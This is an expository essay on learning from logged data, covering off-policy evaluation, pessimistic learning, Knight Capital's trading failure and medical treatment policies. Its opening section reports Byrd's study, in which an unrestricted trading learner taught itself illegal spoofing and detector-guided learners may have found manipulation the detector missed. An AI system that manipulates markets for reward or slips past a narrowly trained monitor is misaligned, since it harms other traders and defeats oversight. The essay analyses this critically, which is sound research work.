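Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. For example, a trader who owns shares might place large buy orders slightly below the market price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid the price up. The first trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. The US Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing in futures and other derivatives, and authorities pursue the same conduct in shares under general bans on manipulation. US law also bans wash trades, in which a trader in effect buys from himself to make a market look busy.

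Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a learning program could discover spoofing on its own. He put the program into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the orders waiting in the market. The program could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the market price, sell, cancel or refresh its offers, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each order. It explored by choosing actions at random, but was more likely to choose those that had done well.

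Byrd compared it with a learner that could only buy, sell or wait. He also trained a detector on a hand-written spoofing program. The detector gave any sequence of 20 orders a score between 0 and 1, and Byrd used it to guide two more learners. One earned less from a profitable trade if its recent orders looked like spoofing. The other became less likely to choose an action that would raise the detector's score.

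| Learner | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Reduced reward for suspicious trades | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner had taught itself to spoof. With smaller orders than those in the table, it made up to about $121,000 a day.

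A driving program crashes less as it learns because a crash lowers its reward, but in Byrd's market the illegal strategy earned the most, so more learning led to more manipulation. Training the trading program in a simulator protects real traders during the trials, but the finished policy is still illegal. The learner that could only buy, sell or wait earns about $61,000 a day less than the spoofer, so its regret relative to the spoofer grows by that amount for as long as it trades. Regret is therefore misleading unless the comparison is with the best *lawful* policy.

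Byrd concludes that the guided learners made good profits without learning to spoof, but the evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. The traders who watched waiting orders lost about $84,000 to $86,000 on average when a guided learner was in the market, compared with less than $2,000 when the learner could only buy, sell or wait. The guided learners may have found a form of manipulation that the detector did not recognise. In testing, the detector missed only one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences, but those sequences all came from the same hand-written program that had supplied its training examples. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises.

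The unrestricted learner's trading may not be illegal on a US futures exchange. The US ban on spoofing applies only to orders placed with the intent to cancel them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban, says that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that a program that spoofs by accident may not break the current ban. A firm that noticed the pattern and left the program running would have a much weaker defence. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent, because it covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

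### Knight Capital's untested code

Trading firms must also install checks that apply to every order, whatever produced it. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from the live market. Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must also set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions and on the number of securities and trading venues it uses.

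Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, showed in August 2012 what can happen without effective limits. The cause was a software fault and not exploration. But orders from code that nobody had retested reached a live market, just as a learner's trial orders might. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how it happened:

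1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the whole order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's "on" switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
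4. On August 1 the new switch turned on the old function on that server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for purchases and sales that it had already completed.

While processing 212 small customer orders, the server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

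Better testing of the new code would probably not have prevented this, because the new code worked on all seven servers that had it. An automatic limit could have stopped it early. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked further orders when the account exceeded it. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without reviewing the others. A limit on orders works even if nobody foresees the next mistake, so it would also limit the losses if a learner's experiment went wrong.

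### How far illegal actions resemble dangerous ones

Many legal limits are written down, so programmers can build them in before the learner acts. The argument against unrestricted exploration assumes that the learner cannot tell in advance which actions are unacceptable, which is false for these limits. A programmer can make a bank's program refuse every applicant under 18, or make a trading program stop at a position of $2 million. A firm can also block its own buy and sell orders from matching each other, which prevents most accidental wash trades.

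A list of permitted actions does not work for spoofing. Every action available to Byrd's learner was legal by itself. Buying shares, placing three more offers to buy, selling the shares and then cancelling the offers looks like spoofing, but the same steps in another order can be innocent. Byrd's most restricted learner could not spoof because it could neither place offers below the market price nor cancel them, though honest traders do both all the time. Even people can find it hard to tell where the legal boundary lies. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) model spoofing together with "pinging", a kind of exploration in which a trader typically sends small orders to detect large hidden ones. They note that the two strategies differ in legal status although both rest on the same idea of manipulation.

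A learner cannot find such a boundary by trial and error either. A car that hits a wall stops at once, but Byrd notes that penalties for breaking financial rules often come years later. Until then, the record shows only a profitable trade. Unlike the physics of braking, the rules can also change in the meantime, as the effects test did through a court ruling.

The legal limits also don't correspond closely to harm. Monedo's random loans left hundreds of extra people in arrears, and nothing in the study suggests that the loans were illegal at the time. One of Knight's offences was failing to label short sales correctly, which by itself would have hurt hardly anyone. Knight's fine was $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it.

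Most breaches of financial law are not catastrophes, because a firm can pay the fine and carry on. But good average performance doesn't excuse a breach, just as it doesn't excuse a catastrophe. A trader who spoofs once in a million orders has still broken the law, regardless of later profits.

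## What recorded data can say about actions nobody took

A learner that isn't allowed to experiment can still study what people have done, using hospitals' treatment records, carmakers' driving logs and banks' loan files. But most of this data comes from careful people. Doctors avoid giving fatal doses and drivers avoid overtaking on blind bends, so the records contain very few examples of the actions a learner most needs to avoid.

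The logging policy is the human or automatic policy in use when the data were recorded. Off-policy evaluation uses those data to estimate how well a different policy would do. It depends on coverage (also called support, overlap or positivity), the degree to which the data contain the actions the new policy would take.

### How reweighting works

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) divides the usual methods into two types. Imputation fits a model to the recorded outcomes and uses it to predict what the new policy's actions would have achieved. Reweighting uses only the recorded outcomes and counts some more heavily than others.

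The standard reweighting formula is the inverse-propensity estimator. "Propensity" here means the probability with which the logging policy took an action.

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over n records. In record i, somebody faced situation xᵢ, took action aᵢ and received reward rᵢ. The record's weight is the probability that the new policy π would have taken that action, π(aᵢ | xᵢ), divided by the probability that the logging policy π₀ would take it, π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

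Suppose a hospital randomly gives each of 1,000 patients either drug A, with a 90% chance, or drug B, with a 10% chance. A death scores −1 and survival scores 0. Of the 100 patients who receive B, 30 die. To evaluate a policy that always gives B, the formula assigns each B patient a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each A patient a weight of 0. The weighted scores add up to −300, and dividing by 1,000 gives −0.3, which corresponds to B's 30% death rate.

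The method works because the logging probabilities cancel. An action that the logging policy takes with probability π₀ makes up that share of the records, so its average contribution is

π₀ × (π / π₀) × average reward = π × average reward

This is exactly what the action would contribute under the new policy. The cancellation works for any π₀ above zero, but a very small π₀ makes the estimate unreliable. If only one patient in 1,000 receives B, that patient has a weight of 1,000, and the estimate is either 0 or −1, depending on whether that patient lives. More records would solve this problem.

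If π₀ is zero for an action, there are no records of it to reweight, so it contributes nothing to the estimate, however good or bad it is. The estimator therefore requires that the logging policy could have taken every action the new policy might take, in every situation where the new policy might take it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this condition full support and show what happens when it is not met.

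### An untried drug that looks perfect

Suppose 100 severely ill patients all received drug A and 40 of them died. For a policy that always gives A, every weight is 1/1, so the estimate is −40/100 = −0.4. For a policy that always gives drug B, every weight is 0/1, so the estimate is 0. This is the highest possible score and would mean that nobody dies, but B gets it only because no patient in the data received B.

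The table compares three policies, taking the 40% death rate for A as exact.

| Policy | Average weight | Estimated value | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| A or B with equal chances | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 to −0.2 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 |

The more often a policy gives the untried drug, B, the higher its estimate. A learner that searches for the policy with the highest estimate would therefore give B to everyone.

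If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the estimates for the same patients and outcomes become 0.6 for A and 0 for B, so B now looks like the worst possible drug. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that the estimator in effect assigns a reward of 0 to every missing action, so the result depends on where 0 lies in the range of rewards. Designers concerned with safety often give harm a negative score and no harm a score of 0, which makes missing actions look as good as possible.

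*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* describes the failure as a division by zero, which at least sounds like something a programmer would notice. <br>

But because every action in the records had a positive probability, a program that follows the formula above returns an ordinary-looking number without ever encountering the zero that this 2023 paper warns about.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average error equals the reward the estimator leaves out, with the sign reversed. If B would kill everyone, its true value is −1 and the estimate is too high by 1. In another example they give, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes actions missing from the data 60% of the time and each of those earns −1, the estimator leaves out −0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1 too, even with unlimited data.

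An average weight well below 1 is a warning sign. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the new policy's probability of taking missing actions add up to 1, so an average weight of 0.5 suggests that half of the policy's decisions have no support in the data. The check needs many records, because a possible but very rare action can also be absent from a small sample.

### Three remedies

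Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with missing actions:

1. Restrict the actions. The learner may choose only actions that the logging policy could have taken in the same situation. This removes the error, but it also rules out a good action that nobody took in exactly that situation, even if the records contain many similar cases.
2. Extrapolate the rewards. The learner fills each gap with a guess, which can be the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a model fitted to the records. The remaining error is the error of the guess.
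3. Restrict the policies. The learner considers only policies that take missing actions with at most a small total probability, which it checks using the average weight.

The researchers tested the remedies on two datasets that they turned into bandit problems. In CIFAR10, the situations are small photographs, the actions are ten possible labels, and the right label earns a reward of 1. In a set of credit-card data, 20 features describe the situation and eight others serve as the rewards of eight actions. For each dataset, they trained a logging policy and set its smallest probabilities to zero, so that the logs lacked some actions. Because they knew the reward of every action, they could check what each learned policy achieved, which nobody can do with hospital records.

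The unmodified estimator did worse as the share of missing actions grew, and much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it removed many of the best ones. Predicting the missing rewards usually worked better than assuming they were as low as possible, but the methods that relied on predictions got much worse when the prediction model was given fewer of the input features. Restricting the policies worked well throughout. On CIFAR10, the policies learned this way labelled about 85% of the test images correctly with 81% of the actions missing, compared with 88% when 43% were missing.

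Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the policies, which is good advice for labelling photographs or recommending films but doesn't protect patients. With a limit of 5%, the learned policy could give the untried drug to five of every 100 severe patients. The error in the estimated average would be at most 0.05, but all five patients could die. Restricting the actions did badly in the experiments, but it is the only one of the three remedies that guarantees nobody receives an untried treatment.

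The experiments were also easier than the drug example, in which no patient with severe illness had received B. If a label was missing for one photograph of a cat, it was usually available for others, so a neural network could learn from those.

Analysts sometimes take the simpler approach of dropping the cases without coverage. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population under study. If a hospital leaves out the severe patients, it may reliably estimate how well B works in mild cases, but it still doesn't know whether to give B to the severe ones.

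### Overrated actions in longer tasks

When actions change the situation, a learner has to judge each action by what it leads to. Many methods do this with a value function, which estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. The learner improves its estimates one recorded step at a time:

new estimate = reward received + estimated value of the best-looking action in the next state

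Value-learning methods estimate an action's value by adding the reward to the estimated value of the next action, which they usually discount slightly. The records supply the reward and the next state, but the learner picks the next action with the highest estimated value, and that action may not be in the records. A neural network will still produce a value for it.

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each truly worth 5. The records cover one of them well, and the network estimates the other nine with random errors of typical size 2. The errors average zero, but the learner takes the highest estimate, which has the largest upward error and will be about 8. It then uses this inflated value to update the values of the states that lead there.

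Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They explain that it does less damage to a learner that can act, because the learner tries the overrated action and corrects its estimate. In a car, trying that action might cause a crash. A learner with only a fixed set of records never gets the correction.

Researchers tested a standard method, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The learner could not act itself and received all its data from another DDPG program. In the first test, that program had moved with a lot of random noise, which made the data more varied. In the second, the two programs trained side by side on identical data. In the third, the data was a million steps by a program that had already learned to hop well.

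In all three tests, the learner that could not act did much worse than the program that supplied its data. This was true even in the side-by-side test, where both programs used the same method and data, and only one of them chose the actions. With the expert's data, the learner soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn. Records of excellent driving could mislead a learner in the same way.

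Fujimoto and colleagues propose keeping the learner close to actions in the data. For tasks without randomness, they prove that a version of this method does at least as well as the logging policy from any recorded state. Another approach, called pessimism, is to give actions a low estimate when data on them are scarce.

### How much coverage is enough

The concentrability coefficient measures coverage in these longer tasks. For each combination of state and action, it compares how often the new policy would reach it with how often the logging policy did, and takes the largest ratio:

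C = max over s, a of d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

d(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at a given step. If the new policy would brake hard on a wet bend in 10% of runs and the recorded drivers did so in 0.1%, C is at least 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues in which the number of records sufficient to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to C, so raising C from 1 to 100 raises that number about 100-fold.

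If the best policy takes even one action that the logging policy never took, the ratio's denominator is zero and C is infinite. According to the same survey, no algorithm can then guarantee an improvement on the logging policy. Steier limits this claim to cases "without further assumptions".

A policy has an infinite coefficient whether it gives the untried drug to one patient in a million or to everybody, so an infinite coefficient does not show how much could go wrong. Giving the drug to one patient in a million can change the average death rate by at most one in a million.

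The condition also doesn't require the data to cover every policy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes coverage of all policies from coverage of a single one and uses human driving records as an example of the second. If those records cover a good policy, a learner can aim to match it without any data on reckless driving. The learner may also do better than any one person in the records. Suppose two doctors see equal numbers of similar patients, and one is better at treating infections while the other is better at treating heart failure. A policy that copies the better doctor for each illness has a coefficient of only 2.

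Varied data can still be insufficient. Che describes a theorem about data that vary in all d features used to describe states and actions. It shows that a learner may need on the order of (d/2)^H records, where H is the number of decisions in a run, even if the value of every policy is a weighted sum of those features. With 20 features and ten decisions, that is about ten billion records. Errors in the estimates for later decisions feed into the estimates for earlier ones and can grow at every step.

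### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the networks had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

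A less accurate program on the same project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern was real because doctors usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population.

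A hospital that sent asthma patients home based on such a model would take away the care that had kept them alive. The model had learned how asthma patients fare under the logging policy, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare if treated at home, and the records contained few such cases.

The researchers did not use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they had no way to see what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the relevant number and change it.

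The pattern reappeared when Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of pneumonia records from 1989, estimated that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For a patient with an 11% risk, 20% lower odds mean a risk of about 9%. The type of model made little difference to these results. A more accurate model doesn't help either, because the pattern is true of the records and the model will learn it more reliably.

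The explanation for asthma is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it directly. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the same project, reports that the doctors thought asthma patients "probably" received immediate care. They also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If so, some of their advantage would remain even if a hospital stopped sending them to intensive care.

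Lengerich and colleagues have stronger evidence for a similar effect in intensive care. In three decades of data from one hospital, patients with dangerously high sodium levels, above 155 units, were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The risk began to fall at 150, where doctors also gave more water and electrolytes. A program that allocated treatment by predicted risk could take it away from the patients who benefit most.

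If the few asthma patients whom doctors sent home had unusually mild pneumonia, their good results would make home treatment look safe. Analysts can correct for this only if they know how ill each patient was. But each extra fact they account for divides the patients into smaller groups, and in many of those groups everyone will have received the same treatment. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between removing hidden differences and keeping enough coverage, meaning similar patients who received different treatments.

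### Why no method can rank missing actions from data alone

The Heaven or Hell problem also arises with recorded data. The 100 severe patients who received A would have left the same records whether B saves everyone or kills everyone, so any method must give B the same score in both cases. B's true value is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the score is wrong by at least half a point in one of them, however many more patients receive A.

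Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, likewise conclude that recorded data cannot in general remove the error when many actions are missing. They propose trying the missing actions and using the records for the rest, which reduces the number of trials but again raises the question of how to run them safely.

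Full coverage therefore requires somebody to have taken the unsafe actions. A logging policy that chose all actions with equal probability would provide it, but Khan and colleagues note that this can be "ethically or financially prohibitive" in high-stakes settings. In the drug example, estimating a death rate of around 60% on B with a standard error of five percentage points would require about 100 patients. About 60 of them would die, compared with 40 if they had taken A. An existing dataset could replace a new trial only if it already included similar deaths.

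Without coverage, a sound method can still report a range for a policy's value. Khan and colleagues split that value into a part the data can determine and a part the data can only bound. Suppose a new policy gives B to 10% of the severe patients and A to the rest. The A patients contribute 0.9 × −0.4 = −0.36. The B patients contribute between −0.1, if they all die, and 0, if they all live. The policy's value is therefore between −0.46 and −0.36. Giving everyone A scores −0.4, so the data can't show which policy is better. A range based only on the worst and best possible outcomes can never prove that an untried drug is an improvement, because the drug might kill every patient. At most, it can show that the drug is no worse than the existing treatment, if that treatment always fails.

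A narrower range requires an assumption. Khan and colleagues mainly assume that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Suppose doctors have given B to patients with severity scores up to 5, and 10% of those with a score of 5 died. If the death rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points per point of severity, it is at most 25% at a score of 8, below the 40% death rate on A. If it can rise by 15 points, it could be as high as 55%, and the data no longer show which treatment is better. The analyst can try several limits to see how much the conclusion depends on them. But data on milder patients cannot prove that a limit still holds for severe ones. If the drug becomes toxic when the kidneys fail, for example, the death rate could suddenly rise faster than the limit allows.

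### Knowledge from outside the records

Physics is often the most reliable source of such assumptions. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road, with a typical friction coefficient of 0.7, needs about 56 metres to stop. If the driver starts braking 30 metres from a wall, the car will hit it at about 68 km/h. An engineer can calculate this from friction measurements taken on a test track, without any crash data. Physics is less useful for predicting whether another driver will give way.

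Pharmacology can often predict the direction of an effect, but is less reliable about its size. Opioid painkillers and benzodiazepine sedatives both slow breathing, so a doctor has good reason to fear high doses of the two together, even if the hospital has never given that combination. Knowing the direction can also limit the possible results. If raising a drug's dose never reduces bleeding, and 20% of patients bled on the highest recorded dose, then at least 20% would bleed on any larger one. That is enough to reject a larger dose if the hospital's limit is 10%, but a minimum rate cannot show that a dose is safe enough to approve.

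Accident records include actions that careful people avoid, because somebody else was careless or unlucky. But they usually omit the times when the same action didn't cause an accident. Fifty crashes after late lane changes could come from 1,000 such lane changes, a crash risk of 5%, or from a million, a risk of one in 20,000. Investigators can learn from the crashes how a late lane change goes wrong, but to estimate how often it does, they also need to know how many didn't end in a crash.

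## Learning cautiously from records and the case of septic shock

A learner that has only records can still improve on current practice, as long as it chooses among actions that people have tried. The most cautious approach is to copy what they did.

### Copying the recorded decisions

In medicine, imitation starts with estimating how often doctors chose each action in each recorded situation. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, did this for loop diuretics, drugs that help a breathless patient's body get rid of excess fluid. They sorted patients' daily conditions from 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan into 60 states and calculated how often doctors gave a diuretic in each. They checked these frequencies by using them to estimate the mortality of patients from 2019, whose records they had set aside.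 The estimate of 6.2% matched the true figure.

A program that gives each treatment as often as the doctors did stays within the data, but we have no reason to expect it to do better than they did, and it may do worse. Suppose doctors give drug B to 30% of patients with a recorded condition, choosing the ones who look frail. If the record doesn't mention frailty, the program gives B to a random 30%. If it instead always chose the doctors' most common treatment, it would avoid their occasional mistakes but also lose any exceptions they made for good reasons.

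### Choosing by the lower bound

Pessimism lets the learner depart from common practice when the data for doing so are strong. A pessimistic learner reverses UCB1's rule: it subtracts the margin of error from each action's average and takes the action with the highest result. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard version is

lower bound = average reward − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of patients who received the treatment and δ is the accepted chance that the true average lies below the bound. With δ at 5%, two treatments might compare like this:

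| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The pessimistic learner chooses A, although B has the higher average. An optimistic learner with the same margins would choose B, because its upper bound is 1.29, compared with 0.84 for A. If B's survival rate stayed at 90%, its lower bound would overtake A's once there were records of about 80 patients treated with B. A treatment with no records has an infinite margin, so the pessimistic learner never chooses it.

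The same subtraction helps when actions have delayed effects. In the earlier example, a random error raised the estimate of a poorly recorded action from 5 to about 8. If the learner subtracts twice the typical error of 2, that estimate drops to about 4 and the learner chooses the well-recorded action.

### Why only the best policy needs good data

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) apply this rule to whole policies in *Policy learning "without" overlap*. For each candidate policy π, the learner estimates a value Q(π) and calculates a margin R(π), which is large if the logging policy rarely took the actions that π would take. It then picks the policy with the highest Q(π) − R(π).

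A learner that ignores the margins needs good data on every policy, because a bad policy with few records can get a high estimate by luck. Jin and colleagues proved that a pessimistic learner needs good data only on the best one. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth, which the margins are designed to make very likely. Then:

1. The true value of the chosen policy is at least its lower bound.
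2. This lower bound is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound, or the learner would have chosen the best policy.
3. The best policy's estimate can be too low by at most its margin R, and the learner subtracts R once more. Its lower bound is therefore at most 2R below its true value.

So the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most 2R, where R is the best policy's margin, however poor the data are on the other policies. If the logging policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least C in every situation, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(CT), where T is the number of records. Jin and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

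The guarantee is hard to use in a hospital because it requires the exact probability with which the logging policy took each action. The operator of a website that randomises its advertisements knows these probabilities, but a doctor doesn't record that she had a 30% chance of choosing drug B. Jin and colleagues leave the use of estimated probabilities to future work and expect it to be difficult, because rare actions provide so little data.

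The guarantee also requires many records. With two treatments that doctors choose equally often and the simplest kind of policy, the constants in the theorem mean that about 3.6 million records are needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a shortfall below 0.1. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the margin by testing it on held-out data instead, and report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets.

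A pessimistic learner never finds a better action that nobody has tried, and it can miss one that doctors have tried only a few times. If B's true survival rate is 90%, then choosing A leads to ten more deaths for every 100 patients. Like the greedy learner, the pessimistic one never tries B and so never corrects the mistake. Jin and colleagues prove that it does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, but even the best of those policies may be much worse than the best policy available.

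### Falling back on the doctors

Where data are scarce, safe policy improvement falls back on the baseline policy, the existing policy known to be acceptable. In a simple version, the learner counts how often each action was recorded in each situation. If an action has too few records, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline does. The learner can then move the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the best results.

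Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 700 patients, B to 250 and C to 50, and the learner requires 100 records of a treatment before it changes how often that treatment is used. C keeps its 5% share, and the other 95% of patients get whichever of A and B did better in the records. A pessimistic learner would probably stop using C. If the learner requires enough records for each change, the new policy is very likely to do about as well as the doctors or better, but any harm from the doctors' use of C will continue.

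Lee and colleagues combine several of these precautions. Their learner avoids actions that doctors rarely took and penalises uncertain ones. It also leaves the decision to doctors in 36 of the 60 states, because giving a diuretic seemed to make little difference to the outcome there. In 22 states it recommends what most doctors already did. In the other two, it departs from the majority by always recommending diuretics. Doctors gave them about a third of the time in those states, so many similar patients had received the recommended treatment.

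Lee and colleagues estimate that the policy would have reduced mortality from 3.8% to 2.2% in the 2,152 stays in 2019 that included one of those two states. Across all 6,805 stays, they estimate a reduction from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a confidence interval that just included no improvement. When they removed the rule about leaving decisions to doctors, every learned policy differed so much from actual practice that they could not evaluate it reliably.

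These are estimates from old records, and no patient has received treatment under the policy. Patients in the two unusual states were older and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why doctors hesitated. If doctors gave diuretics to the patients who looked strong enough to tolerate them, some of the apparent benefit comes from those patients' better health rather than the drug.

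### A good average can still harm individuals

A pessimistic learner can have strong evidence that a treatment works well on average even if the treatment makes many patients worse. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) try to limit this kind of harm in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They count a patient as harmed if the chosen action leads to a worse outcome for that patient than a reference action would have.

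In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only for the first decision lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty from each recorded outcome:

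adjusted reward = outcome − β × estimated harm rate

A larger β makes the learner give up more of the average outcome to avoid harming individuals. The harm rate is hard to estimate because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on both treatments. Suppose surgery has an average outcome of 10 and medication 9, with a standard deviation of 2 for each. If a patient's two possible outcomes are unrelated, surgery harms about 36% of patients. If they have a correlation of 0.9, meaning patients who do well on one treatment nearly always do well on the other, it harms about 13%. The records look the same in both cases, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see how much the results change.

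The method was tested on records of 8,916 simulated HIV patients. With β at 5 and a correlation of zero, its estimated harm rate was 8.1%, compared with 26.8% for a learner that ignored harm, but its average outcome was about 16% lower. With higher correlations, the harm rate was around 11%.

The method cannot make an untried drug safe, because it needs data on both treatments to estimate the harm. Li and colleagues also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If the records are missing something, the comparison between treatments is confounded, meaning a hidden difference between patients can look like an effect of treatment. Attempts to learn treatment rules for septic shock show how serious this problem can be.

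### The AI Clinician

Septic shock is life-threatening low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They have to adjust both as the patient's condition changes, and they often disagree about when.

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn these decisions from records. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, reports that the program learned when to raise or lower fluids and vasopressors, and that its developers concluded its choices were better on average than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's advice.

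This pattern could have appeared even if the advice were useless. Patients who are recovering need little treatment, so a program and a doctor will often agree about them, and most of them survive. Difficult cases produce more disagreement and more deaths. Adjusting for recorded severity reduces the problem, but a doctor at the bedside can see things not in the record.

Critics also questioned how much anyone could learn from the data about a policy so unlike the doctors'. Lee and colleagues cite 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and others for the general point that an evaluation of a learned policy deserves little confidence when the policy differs substantially from current practice.

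### The OVISS rule for vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine, and guidelines suggest considering a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low, but there is little evidence on exactly when to add it. The study, known as OVISS, used records of 14,453 patients already on norepinephrine in 232 US hospitals.

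The program learned its rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers then tested the rule on the records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from three outside datasets, which covered 227 hospitals.

The researchers divided each patient's stay into hours, up to a maximum of 120. Each hour, the program received measurements such as blood pressure and norepinephrine dose and chose whether to start vasopressin, but not the dose or when to stop. The Bottom Line lists the rewards: 1 point for each hour survived, 1 each for improvements in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a sign of poor circulation), 3 for an improvement in organ function, and −20 for death.

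The learned rule gave vasopressin to far more patients than the doctors did. These are the figures for the outside hospitals, with medians for the moment when vasopressin started:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
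| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differs from the doctors mainly in who receives vasopressin. It would have given the drug to at least 5,698 patients whose doctors never used it, more than half of the total. The difference in timing is small. In the Boston dataset, the rule started vasopressin an hour later than the doctors did.

The program was not pessimistic, since its learning method, fitted Q-iteration, could choose without penalty actions that no doctor had taken in a given situation, as The Bottom Line points out. The Bottom Line also questions the rewards. A patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours gets the same 24 points for survival as one who dies after 44 hours, because death subtracts 20 points from 44.

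### How the researchers evaluated the rule

Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated the rule in two ways. The first was weighted importance sampling, a version of the reweighting described earlier. Each patient's weight is the product, over all the hours of the stay, of

(probability that the rule takes the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors take it)

The estimated value of the rule is then

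Σ (weight × total reward) / Σ weight

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients stops a missing action from counting as a reward of zero. But the formula then treats missing actions as if they would turn out like the recorded ones. In the earlier example, where 100 patients all received drug A and 40 died, a policy that gives A or B with equal probability would score −0.4, the same as A alone.

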